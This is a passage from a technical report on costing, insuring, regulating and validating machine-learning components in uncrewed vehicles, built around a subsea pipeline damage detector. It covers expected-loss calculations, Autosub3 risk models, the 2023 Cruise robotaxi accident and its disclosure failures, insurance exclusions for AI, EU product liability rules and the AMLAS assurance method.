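| Interrupted work | The survey company, or a client who pays by the day | A ship waits while its crew checks a vehicle that surfaced needlessly |
| Damage to others | The person who suffers it, until somebody compensates them | A delivery drone falls on a parked car |
| Clean-up | The pipeline's owner | The Huntington Beach spill |
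| Fines | The company that broke the rule | Penalties for incomplete accident reports |
| Grounding of a fleet | The operator of every grounded vehicle | Amazon's pause in drone deliveries in early 2025 |
| Closure of a programme | Investors and employees | The end of the Cruise robotaxi service |

### Expected loss

Engineers can compare such different losses by calculating an expected loss, which is the average cost per year over many years:

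expected loss = f_1·e_1·c_1 + f_2·e_2·c_2 + …

For each type of failure, f is the number of times it happens in a year, e is the chance that the safeguards don't stop it, and c is the cost when they don't. The figures in this example are invented.

| Failure | Times a year | Chance of escaping the safeguards | Cost | Expected loss a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needless alarm that stops the survey | 40 | 50% | $10,000 | $200,000 |
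| Position error that could strand the vehicle | 2 | 1% | $3 million | $60,000 |
| Missed damage that could cause a leak | 4 | 0.5% | $40 million | $800,000 |

Missed damage accounts for three quarters of the total, although it leads to a leak in only about one year in 50. In the other 49 years, the company pays for needless alarms and sees no leak, so its managers may conclude that the detector is too sensitive. The average is also a poor guide to the worst case. A firm worth $10 million cannot absorb a $40 million leak, however rare, so it needs insurance or a contract that limits its liability.

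The chance of escape is often the hardest of the three numbers to estimate, partly because safeguards that share a camera tend to fail together.

### Where to set the alarm threshold

The same method can settle the choice between the two detector settings for the 200,000 pipeline images. Suppose that a false alarm costs $200, which pays for a reviewer's time and an occasional second look by the vehicle. Suppose also that a missed image of damage has a 0.5% chance of leading to a $40 million leak, so that its expected cost is $200,000. Both prices are assumptions. The costs are then:

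- Setting A: 2,000 × $200 + 1 × $200,000 = $600,000
- Setting B: 200 × $200 + 4 × $200,000 = $840,000

Setting A costs $360,000 more in false alarms but avoids three misses. The two settings therefore cost the same when each miss costs $120,000 ($360,000 / 3).

A general rule follows from considering one image at a time. Let q be the probability that the image shows damage, C_F the cost of a false alarm and C_M the cost of a miss. An alarm is worthwhile when

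q·C_M > (1 − q)·C_F, or q > C_F / (C_F + C_M).

At the assumed prices, the limit is 200 / 200,200, or about 0.1%. The detector should therefore flag even an image that is 99.8% likely to show an intact pipe.

A detector's raw score is not a probability, so engineers have to convert it. If p is the share of images that show damage, and Λ is how many times more likely a given score is for a damaged pipe than for an intact one, the odds of damage are Λ·p/(1 − p). For small q, the rule becomes

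Λ > (C_F / C_M) × (1 − p)/p = 0.001 × 9,999 ≈ 10.

With the bell curves used earlier for the scores, Λ reaches 10 at a score of 2.56, between setting A's threshold of 2.33 and setting B's of 3.09. A threshold of 2.56 would produce about 1,050 false alarms and 1.6 misses, at a total cost of about $540,000.

#### When the chance of a leak is a guess

The 0.5% in this calculation is a guess, because few companies have enough records of untreated damage to know how often it causes a leak. The table repeats the calculation for other values.

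| Chance that a miss leads to a leak | Cost per miss | Setting A | Setting B | Best threshold | False alarms at best threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | $20,000 | $420,000 | $120,000 | 3.14 | about 170 |
| 0.3% | $120,000 | $520,000 | $520,000 | 2.69 | about 720 |
| 0.5% | $200,000 | $600,000 | $840,000 | 2.56 | about 1,050 |
| 5% | $2 million | $2.4 million | $8.04 million | 1.98 | about 4,800 |

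Two competent engineers could easily disagree about whether the chance is 0.2% or 0.5%, and would then choose different settings. The number of false alarms worth accepting is almost thirty times as high at the highest guess as at the lowest.

However, wrongly choosing setting B can cost far more than wrongly choosing setting A. Choosing A wastes $300,000 if the true chance of a leak is 0.05%, while choosing B costs an extra $5.64 million if the chance is 5%. Because the expected cost rises in proportion to the chance of a leak, a company that is unsure of that chance should use the average of its guesses, which depends mostly on the high ones. If it considers 0.05%, 0.5% and 5% equally likely, the average is 1.85%, and setting A is clearly better.

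The cost of a false alarm matters just as much as the cost of a miss, because the best threshold depends on their ratio. The break-even cost of a miss falls from $120,000 to $1,200 if a reviewer can dismiss an image for $2, but it may rise into the millions if every alarm makes the vehicle surface.

The example also assigns the cost of a missed place to every missed image. If the images overlap and both settings flag at least one image of each damaged place, setting B is $360,000 cheaper. Engineers should therefore count missed places rather than missed images before they price a miss.

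A survey company that sells inspection data may also have different interests from the pipeline owner who buys it. If the survey company pays for false alarms and the owner pays for leaks, choosing setting B saves the survey company $360,000 but raises the owner's expected loss by $600,000. The owner can avoid this by specifying the detection rate in the contract or by paying for the review of alarms.

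### Models of losing an underwater vehicle

Real data exist for one term of the formula, the probability of losing the vehicle. Britain's National Oceanography Centre lost its research vehicle Autosub2 under an Antarctic ice shelf in 2005, and then had to decide when to risk its 3.6-tonne successor, Autosub3. *Results of Expert Judgments on the Faults and Risks with Autosub3* (Brito and Griffiths, 2009) describes the Centre's method. The vehicle's owner sets an acceptable probability of loss, based on the costs of the vehicle, its operation and its replacement. Engineers then calculate the probability of loss for the planned missions, which go ahead only if it is below that limit.

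Autosub3's records contained 67 faults from 43 missions but no losses, so the engineers could not simply count how often the vehicle disappeared. Instead, they asked experts how likely each fault was to cause a loss in open water, near the coast, under sea ice and under an ice shelf. They then estimated the probability S of surviving a distance r as

S(r) = (1 − P_1/n_1) × (1 − P_2/n_2) × …

The product includes every fault that occurred within that distance. P is the judged probability that the fault leads to a loss, and n is the number of recorded missions that reached the distance at which the fault occurred. For example, if 20 missions reached 10 km and one of them had a fault there with a 40% chance of causing a loss, the probability of surviving beyond 10 km falls by 2%.

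The experts disagreed widely. For an ice shelf, one expert put the chance of loss per fault at 7% on average, and another put it at 39%. Brito and Griffiths therefore built an optimistic and a pessimistic model. The table gives the results for a 2009 expedition to Pine Island Glacier in Antarctica, before any precautions. Fast ice is sea ice attached to the shore.

| Planned missions | Acceptable chance of loss | Optimistic model | Pessimistic model |
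|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum, no fast ice | 10% | 26% | 56% |
| Minimum, with fast ice | 17% | 40% | 81% |
| Full programme, no fast ice | 20% | 53% | 86% |
| Full programme, with fast ice | 23% | 64% | 96% |

Every estimate of the risk was too high to accept, so the team tried to reduce it. It redesigned an actuator that had failed on one mission and removed that mission's faults from the data. It also planned to monitor the vehicle over the first 28 to 48 km before committing it to the ice shelf. Early monitoring helps because many faults appear soon after launch. In the optimistic model, the chance of survival falls by about 10 percentage points over the first 30 km and by only 2 over the next 70 km.

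During the expedition, Autosub3's collision avoidance failed and the vehicle hit the ice 55 km inside the cavity, returning damaged. Experts at the centre judged that such a fault had a 58% chance of causing the loss of the vehicle, and the team added this to the model. The new estimate of the risk of loss was about 5% for each of two further missions, or 9% across the two. The centre's director approved both missions, and the vehicle returned each time.

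The 5% risk estimate may be too low. It assumes 100 km under the ice and 48 km of monitoring, and the published curve gives 5% only if the 48 km is part of the 100 km. If the 100 km comes after the monitoring, the same curve gives about 8% per mission and 15% for the two missions together. We cannot tell from the two safe returns which figure was right, because both vehicles would probably have returned even with a 15% risk.

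Brito, Griffiths and colleagues, in *A Behavioral probabilistic risk assessment framework for managing autonomous underwater vehicle deployments*, compared predicted and observed risk for an Arctic expedition and found a maximum error of 9% and that precautions reduced the risk by up to 24%. But experts also assessed the new data after the expedition, so the comparison partly tests the consistency of expert judgement. Brito and Griffiths (2016), in *A Bayesian approach for predicting risk of autonomous underwater vehicle loss*, extended the method to new environments. Their model adjusts the experts' estimates for the environment's effects on the vehicle and, separately, on its support ship.

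Underwater gliders, slow vehicles that move by changing their buoyancy, have been lost often enough to estimate a loss rate. *Underwater Glider Reliability and Implications for Survey Design* (Brito, Smeed and Griffiths, 2014) covers 205 missions by 56 gliders from 12 European laboratories between 2008 and 2012. Operators lost 10 gliders, about 5% of missions, but technical problems cut missions short much more often, ending 63 early. A deep glider had only about a 50% chance of completing a 90-day mission.

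Operators can buy reliability by sending more vehicles. If each glider fails with probability p during a mission, the chance that at least one of N gliders survives each of M successive missions is

(1 − p^N)^M.

If each glider has a 50% chance of completing a 90-day mission, two consecutive missions have a 25% chance of covering six months with one glider at a time, 56% with two and 88% with four. This calculation assumes independent failures, so it is too optimistic if a software fault affects every glider.

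The cost of a failure also depends on where it happens. Five of the 10 lost gliders were in polar waters, where emergency recovery is rarely possible. Near a harbour, the same fault might have meant losing only a day's work.

None of these models measures the risk from machine learning. Mechanical problems were the largest group of Autosub3 faults, at 20 of 67, and leaks were the most common reason glider missions ended early. An undetected error in a learned component would not appear in a fault log. A new software version can also change the risk suddenly, while the data still include missions run with older versions. Operators could still use the method for learned components if they recorded wrong outputs as faults and asked experts what each could have caused.

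### The Cruise accident of October 2023

In the models, the cost of an accident is fixed, but a company's response can multiply it. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and fled. The impact threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The driverless car ran over her and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres). She survived with severe injuries.

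In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) reconstructs the accident using an investigation that Cruise commissioned. The table lists the main events, timed from the robotaxi's impact.

| Seconds | What happened |
|---|---|
| −7.7 | The robotaxi predicts that the pedestrian will cross its lane and keeps accelerating. |
| −4.8 | Its predicted paths for the pedestrian and the Nissan are consistent with a collision, but the software does not consider one. |
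| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the pedestrian. |
| −2.0 | The robotaxi stops tracking her, apart from intermittent detections. |
| −0.78 | She enters its lane, 21.5 feet ahead. Braking now would avoid her, but the car speeds up slightly. |
| −0.25 | The software commands braking and steering. |
| 0 | The car hits her at 18.6 mph, and the software classifies the crash as a side impact. |
| 1.78 | The car stops. |
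| 1.83 | It starts to pull over, with her trapped underneath. |
| 8.8 | It comes to its final stop. |

The investigation found no hardware or software fault, so the accident fits the definition of misbehaviour used here. At least one machine-learning component contributed by predicting that the pedestrian would be out of the way in time, which led the car to accelerate towards the crosswalk. She did leave the car's lane in time, but the car was moving faster as a result when she was thrown back into the lane. Koopman does not establish how much of the later tracking and crash classification relied on machine learning.

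The fallback mode caused the dragging. The car was designed to leave the traffic lane after a collision, and it began to do so a twentieth of a second after stopping. Remote staff connected within five seconds, but it was already moving. Its side camera showed the pedestrian's legs, but the software did not recognise them. The car stopped only because a wheel was slipping, and it might otherwise have dragged her up to 100 feet. Koopman's *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) points out that waiting for remote confirmation before moving would have prevented the dragging. Such a wait blocks traffic for a minute, which is much less harmful than moving when it is unsafe.

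#### The cost of the disclosure

By the time Cruise spoke to regulators and the press the next day, more than 100 of its employees, including the chief executive, knew about the dragging. Cruise showed the full video to city officials, but journalists saw a version that ended at the impact. Cruise's first two written reports to the federal National Highway Traffic Safety Administration left out the dragging. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said Cruise had not told it about the dragging either. Cruise blamed this partly on a poor internet connection while it played the video.

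The department suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. Cruise then recalled 950 vehicles, eleven employees involved in the briefings left, the chief executive resigned, and the company cut 24% of its workforce. In 2024, Cruise incurred penalties of $112,500 from California's utilities commission and $1.5 million from NHTSA, and a $500,000 criminal fine in a settlement with the US Department of Justice. The press reported that the pedestrian's settlement was between $8 million and $12 million. In December 2024, General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi programme, on which it had spent more than $10 billion.

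| Cost | Main cause |
|---|---|
| Settlement with the pedestrian | The accident |
| Recall of 950 vehicles | The accident |
| Three penalties, about $2.1 million in all | Incomplete or false information |
| Suspended permits | Both |
| Departures and job cuts | Both, mainly through the suspension |
| End of the programme | Both, along with high costs and competition |

The fines were the smallest part of Cruise's loss, and the suspension did far more damage because it stopped the whole business. Koopman writes that Cruise's failure to disclose that its car had dragged an injured person, more than the accident itself, was arguably the main reason for the shutdown. The law firm that led the investigation called the suspension the result of a "self-inflicted wound". This is plausible, since a regulator that cannot trust a company's reports has little choice but to stop its cars. But full disclosure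 might have shortened the suspension without preventing it, because the dragging was serious in itself and Cruise had already faced restrictions after an earlier collision with a fire engine.

General Motors had spent most of the $10 billion before the accident, so the entire sum cannot be counted as the accident's cost. The company attributed its decision to the time and money needed to expand and to growing competition. The accident probably brought that decision forward, but nobody can say by how much.

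In the expected-loss formula, c should account for the chance of a grounding. Suppose a company with 950 cars loses $200 a day for each idle car. A three-month grounding would cost about $17 million, more than the reported settlement with the pedestrian. Even a 10% chance of a grounding after a serious accident adds $1.7 million to that accident's expected cost.

### Insurance for unmanned vehicles

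Insurance can spread such losses, but its limits matter greatly for remote operations. *Insurance for autonomous underwater vehicles* (Griffiths, Bose and colleagues, 2007) reports that the premium depends on the level of autonomy, the team's experience and the operating environment. Oregon State University (2024) quotes a premium for each deployment of its marine equipment, based on the equipment's value and type, any transit, an assigned rate and the number of days at risk.

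One standard policy illustrates what an owner gets. Thomas Miller Specialty Offshore's *Marine & Offshore Equipment Terms and Conditions* (2021) covers loss of or damage to the equipment itself. Other costs have separate limits:

| Cost | Maximum payment |
|---|---|
| Search, salvage and wreck removal, combined | 25% of the equipment's value or $1 million, whichever is less |
| Lost revenue (optional) | $250,000 |
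| Damage to other vessels in a collision (optional) | $1 million |
| Pollution from the insured equipment (optional) | $1 million |
| All optional cover, combined | $1 million for each loss |

For a boat worth $186,000, the insurer would pay at most $46,500 for search, salvage and wreck removal combined. A ship costing $30,000 a day would use that up in less than two days. The insurer may also stop a search and replace the boat.

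The pollution cover applies only to pollution from the insured equipment, such as fluid from a damaged vehicle. It would not pay for the $40 million leak in the example, because that oil comes from a pipeline whose damage the vehicle failed to report. The survey company would need separate liability insurance for bad inspection data, and the pipeline's owner would need its own pollution cover.

The policy requires trained people to supervise the equipment at all times and forbids operating it beyond the manufacturer's limits for depth, current or visibility. It excludes work under ice and direct interaction with live pipelines unless the insurer agrees in writing beforehand. The owner must also disclose novel technology and any change that materially alters the risk. Failing to disclose a material fact can void the entire policy, so a company that installs a new learned controller should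 tell its insurer before the next dive.

The law on larger uncrewed vessels is less settled. Buğra (2020) analysed whether hull insurance can always treat operators on shore like the master or crew of a traditional ship, and concluded that several legal uncertainties and problems need attention before anyone revises the standard terms to suit remotely operated vessels. The marine insurer Gard notes that some rules depend on the shipowner's own fault or knowledge, but an owner could reasonably claim to have relied on the engineers who designed the software. Gard also notes that most marine property policies exclude losses from cyber threats. An error without an attacker may fall outside such an exclusion, depending on the policy's exact wording.

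#### Exclusions for AI

Until recently, most policies did not mention AI, and a claim depended on the general wording. Insurers are now adding explicit AI terms, which exclude cover more often than they provide it, according to the law firm Fenwick. In January 2026, the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. One, CG 40 47, removes cover from a company's general liability policy for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising out of generative AI. By July, insurers were increasingly asking state regulators for permission to use the new forms, according to a lawyer who defends companies in insurance disputes (Insurance Journal, 2026).

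It is uncertain whether such an exclusion applies to a damage detector. Big I's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* quotes the definition of generative AI, which covers a machine-based learning system or model "with the ability to create content or responses".

- A language model that writes a vehicle's mission plan clearly fits.
- A network that only labels a pipe as intact or damaged creates no content in the ordinary sense, but an insurer could argue that a label is a response.
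- A detector trained on artificial images of damage is harder still, because the insurer might argue that its errors arise out of the generative model that made the images.

No court appears to have ruled on these questions yet. An operator can avoid the argument by asking the insurer to name the vehicle's software in the policy and confirm that it is covered.

### The new EU rules on product liability

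A person harmed by a vehicle may be able to claim from its manufacturer instead of its operator. In the European Union, Directive 2024/2853 replaces the 1985 product liability rules, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law (EU Monitor, *Directive 2024/2853*, 2024). The directive applies to products that reach the market after that date, so vehicles already in service mostly remain under the old rules.

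The new EU Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of negligence. It expressly treats software as a product, including standalone AI and AI components in other products (Latham & Watkins, *New EU Product Liability Directive Comes Into Force*, 2024). If a defective obstacle detector causes a delivery drone to injure someone, the injured person could claim from the drone's manufacturer and potentially from the detector's supplier. They would still have to show the defect, the damage and a link between the two.

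The EU directive on liability for defective products excludes most business losses. Only natural persons can claim, according to a summary by the European Parliament, and only for death, injury, damage to property, or the loss of data that they do not use professionally. The directive excludes the defective product itself and property used exclusively for professional purposes. It covers property with both private and professional uses, according to Cuatrecasas' *New directive on liability for defective products* (2024).

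| Harm from a defective learned component | Covered by the directive? |
|---|---|
| A drone injures a passer-by | Yes |
| A drone damages a family's car | Yes |
| An uncrewed boat sinks a boat that its owner uses for both fishing trips and holidays | Yes |
| An uncrewed boat sinks a company's workboat | No |
| The vehicle destroys itself | No |
| A missed leak costs a pipeline company oil, repairs and clean-up | No |
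| A spill closes a fishery, and crews lose income | No |

The new rules therefore matter more for delivery drones and robotaxis than for inspection vehicles, which mostly work far from private people and their property. A pipeline company that loses money because a detector missed a crack has to rely on its contract with the survey company or on national law, under which it may have to prove negligence. The contract should specify who pays for a missed defect and the maximum amount, because the survey company's standard terms may limit compensation to the price of the survey.

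## Validating the learning process, from data to deployment

A contract can settle who pays for a missed defect, but to make a miss less likely, engineers have to examine how the detector came to behave as it does. They can learn little about this from its code. A reviewer can check a conventional rule, such as "surface when the battery falls below 20%", by finding the line that implements it and testing values on both sides of the limit. A neural network's code mostly multiplies and adds numbers, and the same code could detect cracks or starfish, depending on its weights, the millions of values set by training.

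Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning in Certified Systems*, a white paper by specialists from the aviation, rail and car industries, explain that data determine how a learned component behaves, rather than instructions as in a classical algorithm. Mattioli, Delaborde and colleagues (2022), in *Empowering the trustworthiness of ML-based critical systems through engineering activities*, add that engineers normally trace each requirement through the design to a test, but cannot do this with a neural network because training data replace much of the design. They suggest treating the data as detailed requirements. For example, if annotators label rusty pipes as intact, the network will learn to ignore rust even if its code has no errors.

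Delseny and colleagues distinguish three errors that arise in learning. Let R be a network's average error on new images. Let f be the ideal detector, h* the best network of the chosen type, ĥ the one that fits the training data best, and h′ the one that training actually finds. Then

R(h′) − R(f) = [R(h*) − R(f)] + [R(ĥ) − R(h*)] + [R(h′) − R(ĥ)].

- **Approximation error**, R(h*) − R(f), is large if the network is too simple to represent a thin crack.
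- **Estimation error**, R(ĥ) − R(h*), is large if the training images are too few or unrepresentative.
- **Optimisation error**, R(h′) − R(ĥ), is large if training stops at a poor solution.

If these were 2, 6 and 1 percentage points, a network with no programming mistakes would still have an error rate 9 points higher than the ideal detector's, and two thirds of that gap would come from the data. Engineers cannot measure the three exactly because nobody knows f, so they can only collect evidence about each step that produced the network.

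### The AMLAS method

Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) at the University of York set out a way to collect this evidence in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems*, or AMLAS. The result is a safety case, defined as a "structured argument, supported by a body of evidence" that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. AMLAS has six stages: scoping, safety requirements, data management, model learning, verification and deployment. Engineers work through them during development and return to earlier stages whenever a later one exposes a problem. At the end of each stage, they write the corresponding part of the argument.

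AMLAS mainly suits networks that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before use, such as the pipeline detector. It covers only the learned component and is applied on the assumption that the team responsible for the whole vehicle has identified the right hazards. That team has to show that it did.

### From a hazard to a requirement

For the pipeline detector, the main hazard is damage that goes unreported and grows into a leak. Suppose that a survey passes four damaged places on average, that each unreported one has a 0.5% chance of causing a leak, and that the owner accepts one such leak per 1,000 surveys. If the detector misses a share m of damaged places, then

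4 × m × 0.005 ≤ 0.001, so m ≤ 5%.

The detector must therefore flag at least 95% of damaged places. AMLAS requires engineers to turn such a target into performance and robustness requirements that they can measure on the network's output. In Hawkins and colleagues' example of pedestrians at a crossing, the network must locate a feature within 5 pixels and recognise people with an accuracy of at least 0.93, whatever their pose. For the pipeline, the performance requirements could be the 95% target and at most 2,000 false alarms per survey. The robustness requirement could be that the detector meets both at 1 to 3 metres from the pipe, in visibility down to 3 metres, and with marine growth on up to half of the surface.

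The evidence for this stage comes from expert review or simulation. In a simulation, engineers can model a detector that only just meets the requirements and check whether the operation would be safe enough.

The stage fails if the hazard analysis is too narrow. Analysts who consider only injuries will write no requirement about cracks in a pipeline far from people, and no later test will cover them. It can also fail if engineers give too much credit to a backup. AMLAS lets them relax a requirement if a person or another component provides a check, so if a reviewer caught half of the damage the detector missed, the detector could be allowed to miss 10%. But a reviewer who opens only the flagged images catches none of the missed damage. Hawkins and colleagues also warn about automation bias, a form of over-trust.

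### Requirements on the data

AMLAS sorts data requirements into four kinds. The pipeline examples are illustrations.

| Property | Requirement for the pipeline detector | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | The images match the vehicle's camera and height | Many images come from divers, who work closer to the pipe |
| Completeness | The images cover the stated conditions and their combinations | Nobody listed the colour of the silt as a condition |
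| Accuracy | Two inspectors label each image and discuss disagreements | Neither can see corrosion under marine growth |
| Balance | Each type of damage appears often enough in each condition | All the corrosion comes from one pipe |

How people settle disagreements over labels can greatly affect a model's accuracy. Hawkins and colleagues cite a study of eye scans in which the same model made 30% fewer errors when three specialists agreed on the labels by discussion instead of majority vote. The balance of the data also matters. For a DeepMind model that detects kidney failure, 93.6% of the data came from men, although doctors would use it for women as well.

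Completeness is the hardest of the four to achieve. To cover 43 types of road sign at seven times of day, in seven kinds of weather and with eight levels of obstruction, engineers need images of 16,856 combinations. For the pipeline, even four types of damage, three levels of visibility, three of marine growth, three kinds of seabed and two kinds of lighting make 216 combinations. A survey that photographs four damaged places, each under one set of conditions, covers at most four of them. AMLAS accepts that most practical datasets have gaps, but engineers must find the gaps and explain why the system is safe despite them.

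#### Keeping test data separate

Engineers divide the data into three sets. They use development data to create the network, internal test data to compare versions, and verification data only once the developers consider the network ready. The people who collect the verification data should look for realistic ways to make the network fail. They should keep their images from the developers, because a developer who sees an image the network failed on can train the network to pass that image without fixing the general weakness.

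Overlapping photographs make it easy to break this separation by accident. Suppose that the vehicle takes five pictures of every damaged place, and that a program puts 60% of all pictures, chosen at random, into the development data. The chance that a given verification picture has at least one near-duplicate in the development data is

1 − 0.4⁴ ≈ 97%.

If data from the same place were used for both training and verification, the network would do well partly by remembering the place. Engineers should assign all the data from each place to a single set, and preferably keep an entire pipeline for verification.

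#### When synthetic damage is acceptable

Real damage is rare, so developers may have to create artificial examples, as Spahić did. AMLAS permits this where real examples would be too dangerous or expensive to collect. The developers must document how they made the images, identify how the images differ from reality, and show that the differences do not matter for safety.

That last condition is much easier to meet for training than for testing. Poor synthetic images in the training data may produce a poor detector, but a test on real damage will reveal the problem. It will go undetected if the test images are also synthetic.

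| Use of synthetic damage | Acceptable? | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Training the network | Yes | It improves results on real images |
| Searching for failures | Yes | An expert confirms that the images are realistic |
| Comparing clear and murky water | Usually | The images differ only in the condition under test |
| Measuring the detection rate for real damage | Not alone | Results on real damage agree |

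A detector that misses a realistic synthetic crack would probably miss a similar real one. Finding the synthetic crack is weaker evidence that it would find a real one, since it may have recognised the editing. Hawkins and colleagues describe a related danger in training. If most hazardous examples come from a simulator and most safe ones from real sensors, a network may learn to tell them apart by their noise.

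Engineers can check for this by using the same software to blend a patch of intact steel from one photograph into a photograph of another intact pipe, then running the detector on the result. If the detector flags 40% of these pictures but only 1% of untouched ones, it has learned to detect blending. Asking an inspector whether the pictures look real is less reliable, because a network can pick up traces that people cannot see.

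Another way to test the detector is to damage scrap pipe and lower it to the seabed. The light, silt and camera are then real, though a saw cut may not look like a crack that has grown over several years. Testing on even a few dozen damaged spots would show more about how well the detector works than testing on thousands of edited photographs in which the damage was always drawn the same way.

### Training and verification

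During training, the developers log their decisions, such as the type of network, its settings and when they stopped training. This log and the internal test results are the evidence that they trained the network sensibly. They can still choose the wrong model at the end. Hawkins and colleagues imagine five candidate models that all meet the minimum accuracy for every class but have different strengths. Developers who choose by average accuracy will tend to pick the model that is best at recognising common damage, such as dents, even if another is better at recognising the cracks that cause leaks.

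Verification then tests the chosen network on data that its developers have not seen. A separate team should do this, and AMLAS requires more independence for more critical components. The team records a result for every safety requirement and reports it by condition. It should also test conditions between the obvious ones. In one AMLAS example, a network predicts stopping distances safely across a range of evenly spaced conditions, except at three isolated points. The testers must then collect more data around those points to find how far each unsafe region extends.

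Some properties can be proved mathematically. Researchers have proved, for example, that a neural-network version of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones, gives consistent alerts within given regions. Such proofs work best when the inputs are a few physical quantities, such as distance and speed. For images, a typical proof shows that the network's answer stays the same if no pixel changes by more than a small amount, such as 0.06. Hawkins and colleagues point out that a user can learn little from this about how the network will perform in rain. A cloud of silt changes most pixels by far more than such a proof covers.

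Verification results can therefore be correct for the test setup without applying to the deployed system. A team might test a model on full-size photographs using a powerful office computer, while the vehicle shrinks every image before processing it. AMLAS includes a claim that the test platform represents the real one, but leaves the supporting argument to the user.

### Integration and monitoring

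After verification, engineers install the network on the vehicle and test the two together in realistic scenarios. They also write down the errors they expect and show that the rest of the system can tolerate them. In one AMLAS example, a pedestrian detector cannot reach its required accuracy of 80% in every frame, so the system uses the majority result from several frames.

The same technique could be harmful on a pipeline. If the network has an 80% chance of detecting damage in each of five pictures and its errors are independent, a majority vote finds 94% of damaged places. But a hairline crack may be visible in only one picture because of the angle of the light, and a majority vote will then miss it every time. Raising an alarm if any of the five pictures shows damage avoids this, but causes false alarms at about 4.9% of intact places, compared with 1% for a single picture, again if the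 errors are independent. A network that passed verification can therefore fail its requirement because of a few lines of ordinary code around it.

The safest field test is a shadow deployment, in which the new detector runs on real surveys while staff keep making decisions as before. This shows how well the detector works in real water conditions, though few surveys will include enough damage to reveal what it misses.

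Once the detector is in use, AMLAS requires runtime monitors for the assumptions behind the safety case, such as minimum visibility, and for the network's outputs and internal states. This is difficult in practice. *Identifying machine learning deviations*, a guidance page from the Assuring Autonomy International Programme, the York programme behind AMLAS, gives the objective of finding possible causes of such deviations, but its practical guidance reads "To be determined".

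Missed damage is especially hard to monitor. With setting A from the earlier example, one damaged image is among about 198,000 that the detector did not flag. An inspector who checks 1,000 of these at random has a 0.5% chance of finding it. The operator will learn more by placing objects with known damage along the route, or by comparing the detector's reports with measurements of wall thickness taken from inside the pipe.

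### Revalidation after an update

AMLAS applies to every deployment of the component, not only the first. A new version can be better on average but worse on the cases that matter most, as the first neural network in the Manzana eagle study was. Suppose the old detector finds 95 of 100 damaged places in the verification data and the new one finds 96. The four that the new one misses may all be cracks that the old one found.

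How much the engineers need to repeat depends on the change. The table gives a reasonable minimum for the pipeline detector.

| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| Retrained network | All verification tests, with a comparison of individual misses |
| New alarm threshold | Missed damage, false alarms and the reviewers' workload |
| New camera or vehicle | Data relevance, verification with new images, integration tests |
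| Smaller network for the onboard computer | All verification tests on that computer, especially for rare damage |
| New region or type of pipe | Everything from the hazard analysis onwards |
| New software for another sensor | Integration tests, including loss of that sensor |

Small changes also need verification, as the software update before Amazon's MK30 crashes showed. But updates use up verification data. Once developers have retrained the detector to pass the images it failed on, those images become development data, and the next version must be verified on new ones. For a company with four damaged places per survey, this could limit how often it can responsibly update the detector.

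### A safety case for the pipeline detector

The top claim might be that the detector flags at least 95% of damaged places during surveys of this company's pipelines, within the stated conditions. This claim depends on six sub-claims.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A 95% detection rate keeps the risk of a leak acceptable | Hazard analysis, leak records, expert review | The 0.5% chance of a leak is a guess |
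| The data represent the pipelines and their damage | Label checks, counts for each combination of conditions | Very little real damage |
| The developers trained and chose the network sensibly | Development log, internal tests | The choice may favour common damage |
| The network meets the requirement on damage it has not seen | Tests by an independent team | Most of the test damage is synthetic |
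| The detector works equally well on the vehicle | Sea trials, tests on the onboard computer | Shrinking the images may remove fine cracks |
| The claim stays true during use | Monitoring, planted damage, tests after updates | Missed damage leaves no record |

Verification on damage examples not used in training is the weakest part of the process, because engineers cannot produce real damage on demand. Equinor's images showed too little damage even for training, and a convincing test would need further examples. Engineers can fix most of the other weaknesses with more work, such as testing full-size images or interviewing more experts about leaks.

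The top claim holds only if every sub-claim does, so it can be no more likely than the least likely of them. If five of the sub-claims are each 95% likely and the one about verification is 50% likely, the top claim is at most 50% likely, however strong the evidence about the training process. If the sub-claims are independent, its probability is 0.95⁵ × 0.5, or about 39%.

A company in this position should make a smaller claim. It might have enough real examples to show that the detector finds displaced anode covers and large dents in clear water. Staff would still examine the images for cracks and corrosion. This would save less labour, but the company could defend the claim, and each survey would add labelled examples to support a more ambitious one later.

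### Safety cases as paperwork

A common objection to safety cases is that companies write them to support decisions they have already made. By the time the document is due, the company has paid for the vehicle and promised the client a date. The engineers know what the conclusion has to be, so they look for evidence that supports it and explain away the rest.

Safety cases have missed fatal hazards in conventional systems. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft with a recently completed safety case caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official 2009 review found that the safety case had missed the fire hazard, and that many of those who worked on it had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe.

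AMLAS is open to the same abuse because it often lets engineers substitute a justification for evidence. If the data do not meet a requirement, engineers must justify the discrepancy, which a determined team can nearly always find a way to do. The guidance also came out before its planned case studies, so it offered no evidence that companies that follow it have fewer accidents.

Defenders of safety cases can reply that the company would make its decision anyway, and that without a written argument nobody could see the reasons for it. In the pipeline example, an outsider can see from the table within minutes that most of the test damage is synthetic. AMLAS also makes it harder to write the argument afterwards, because the logs and data requirements have to exist during the work, and it requires people who did not build the network to try to make it fail.

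These replies are good, but they depend on someone having both the independence to find a gap and the authority to stop the deployment. A reviewer whom the developer pays and can replace may have neither. Companies can reduce the problem by fixing the pass mark before the tests, publishing failed tests along with successful ones, and letting the client or insurer choose the reviewer. If a company's safety cases have never led it to delay or restrict a system, they are probably a formality. By contrast, Autosub3's risk assessment led the team to change the vehicle and the mission plan.

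### Standards and regulations in late 2026

Regulators could also apply outside pressure, but few binding rules yet cover learned components in remote operations. The table shows the state of regulation in early December 2026.

| Document | Status | Binding? | Covers environmental harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Published in 2024, successor in preparation | No | Yes |
| DNV's practice for AI-enabled systems | Published in 2023 | Only through a contract | If the parties include it |
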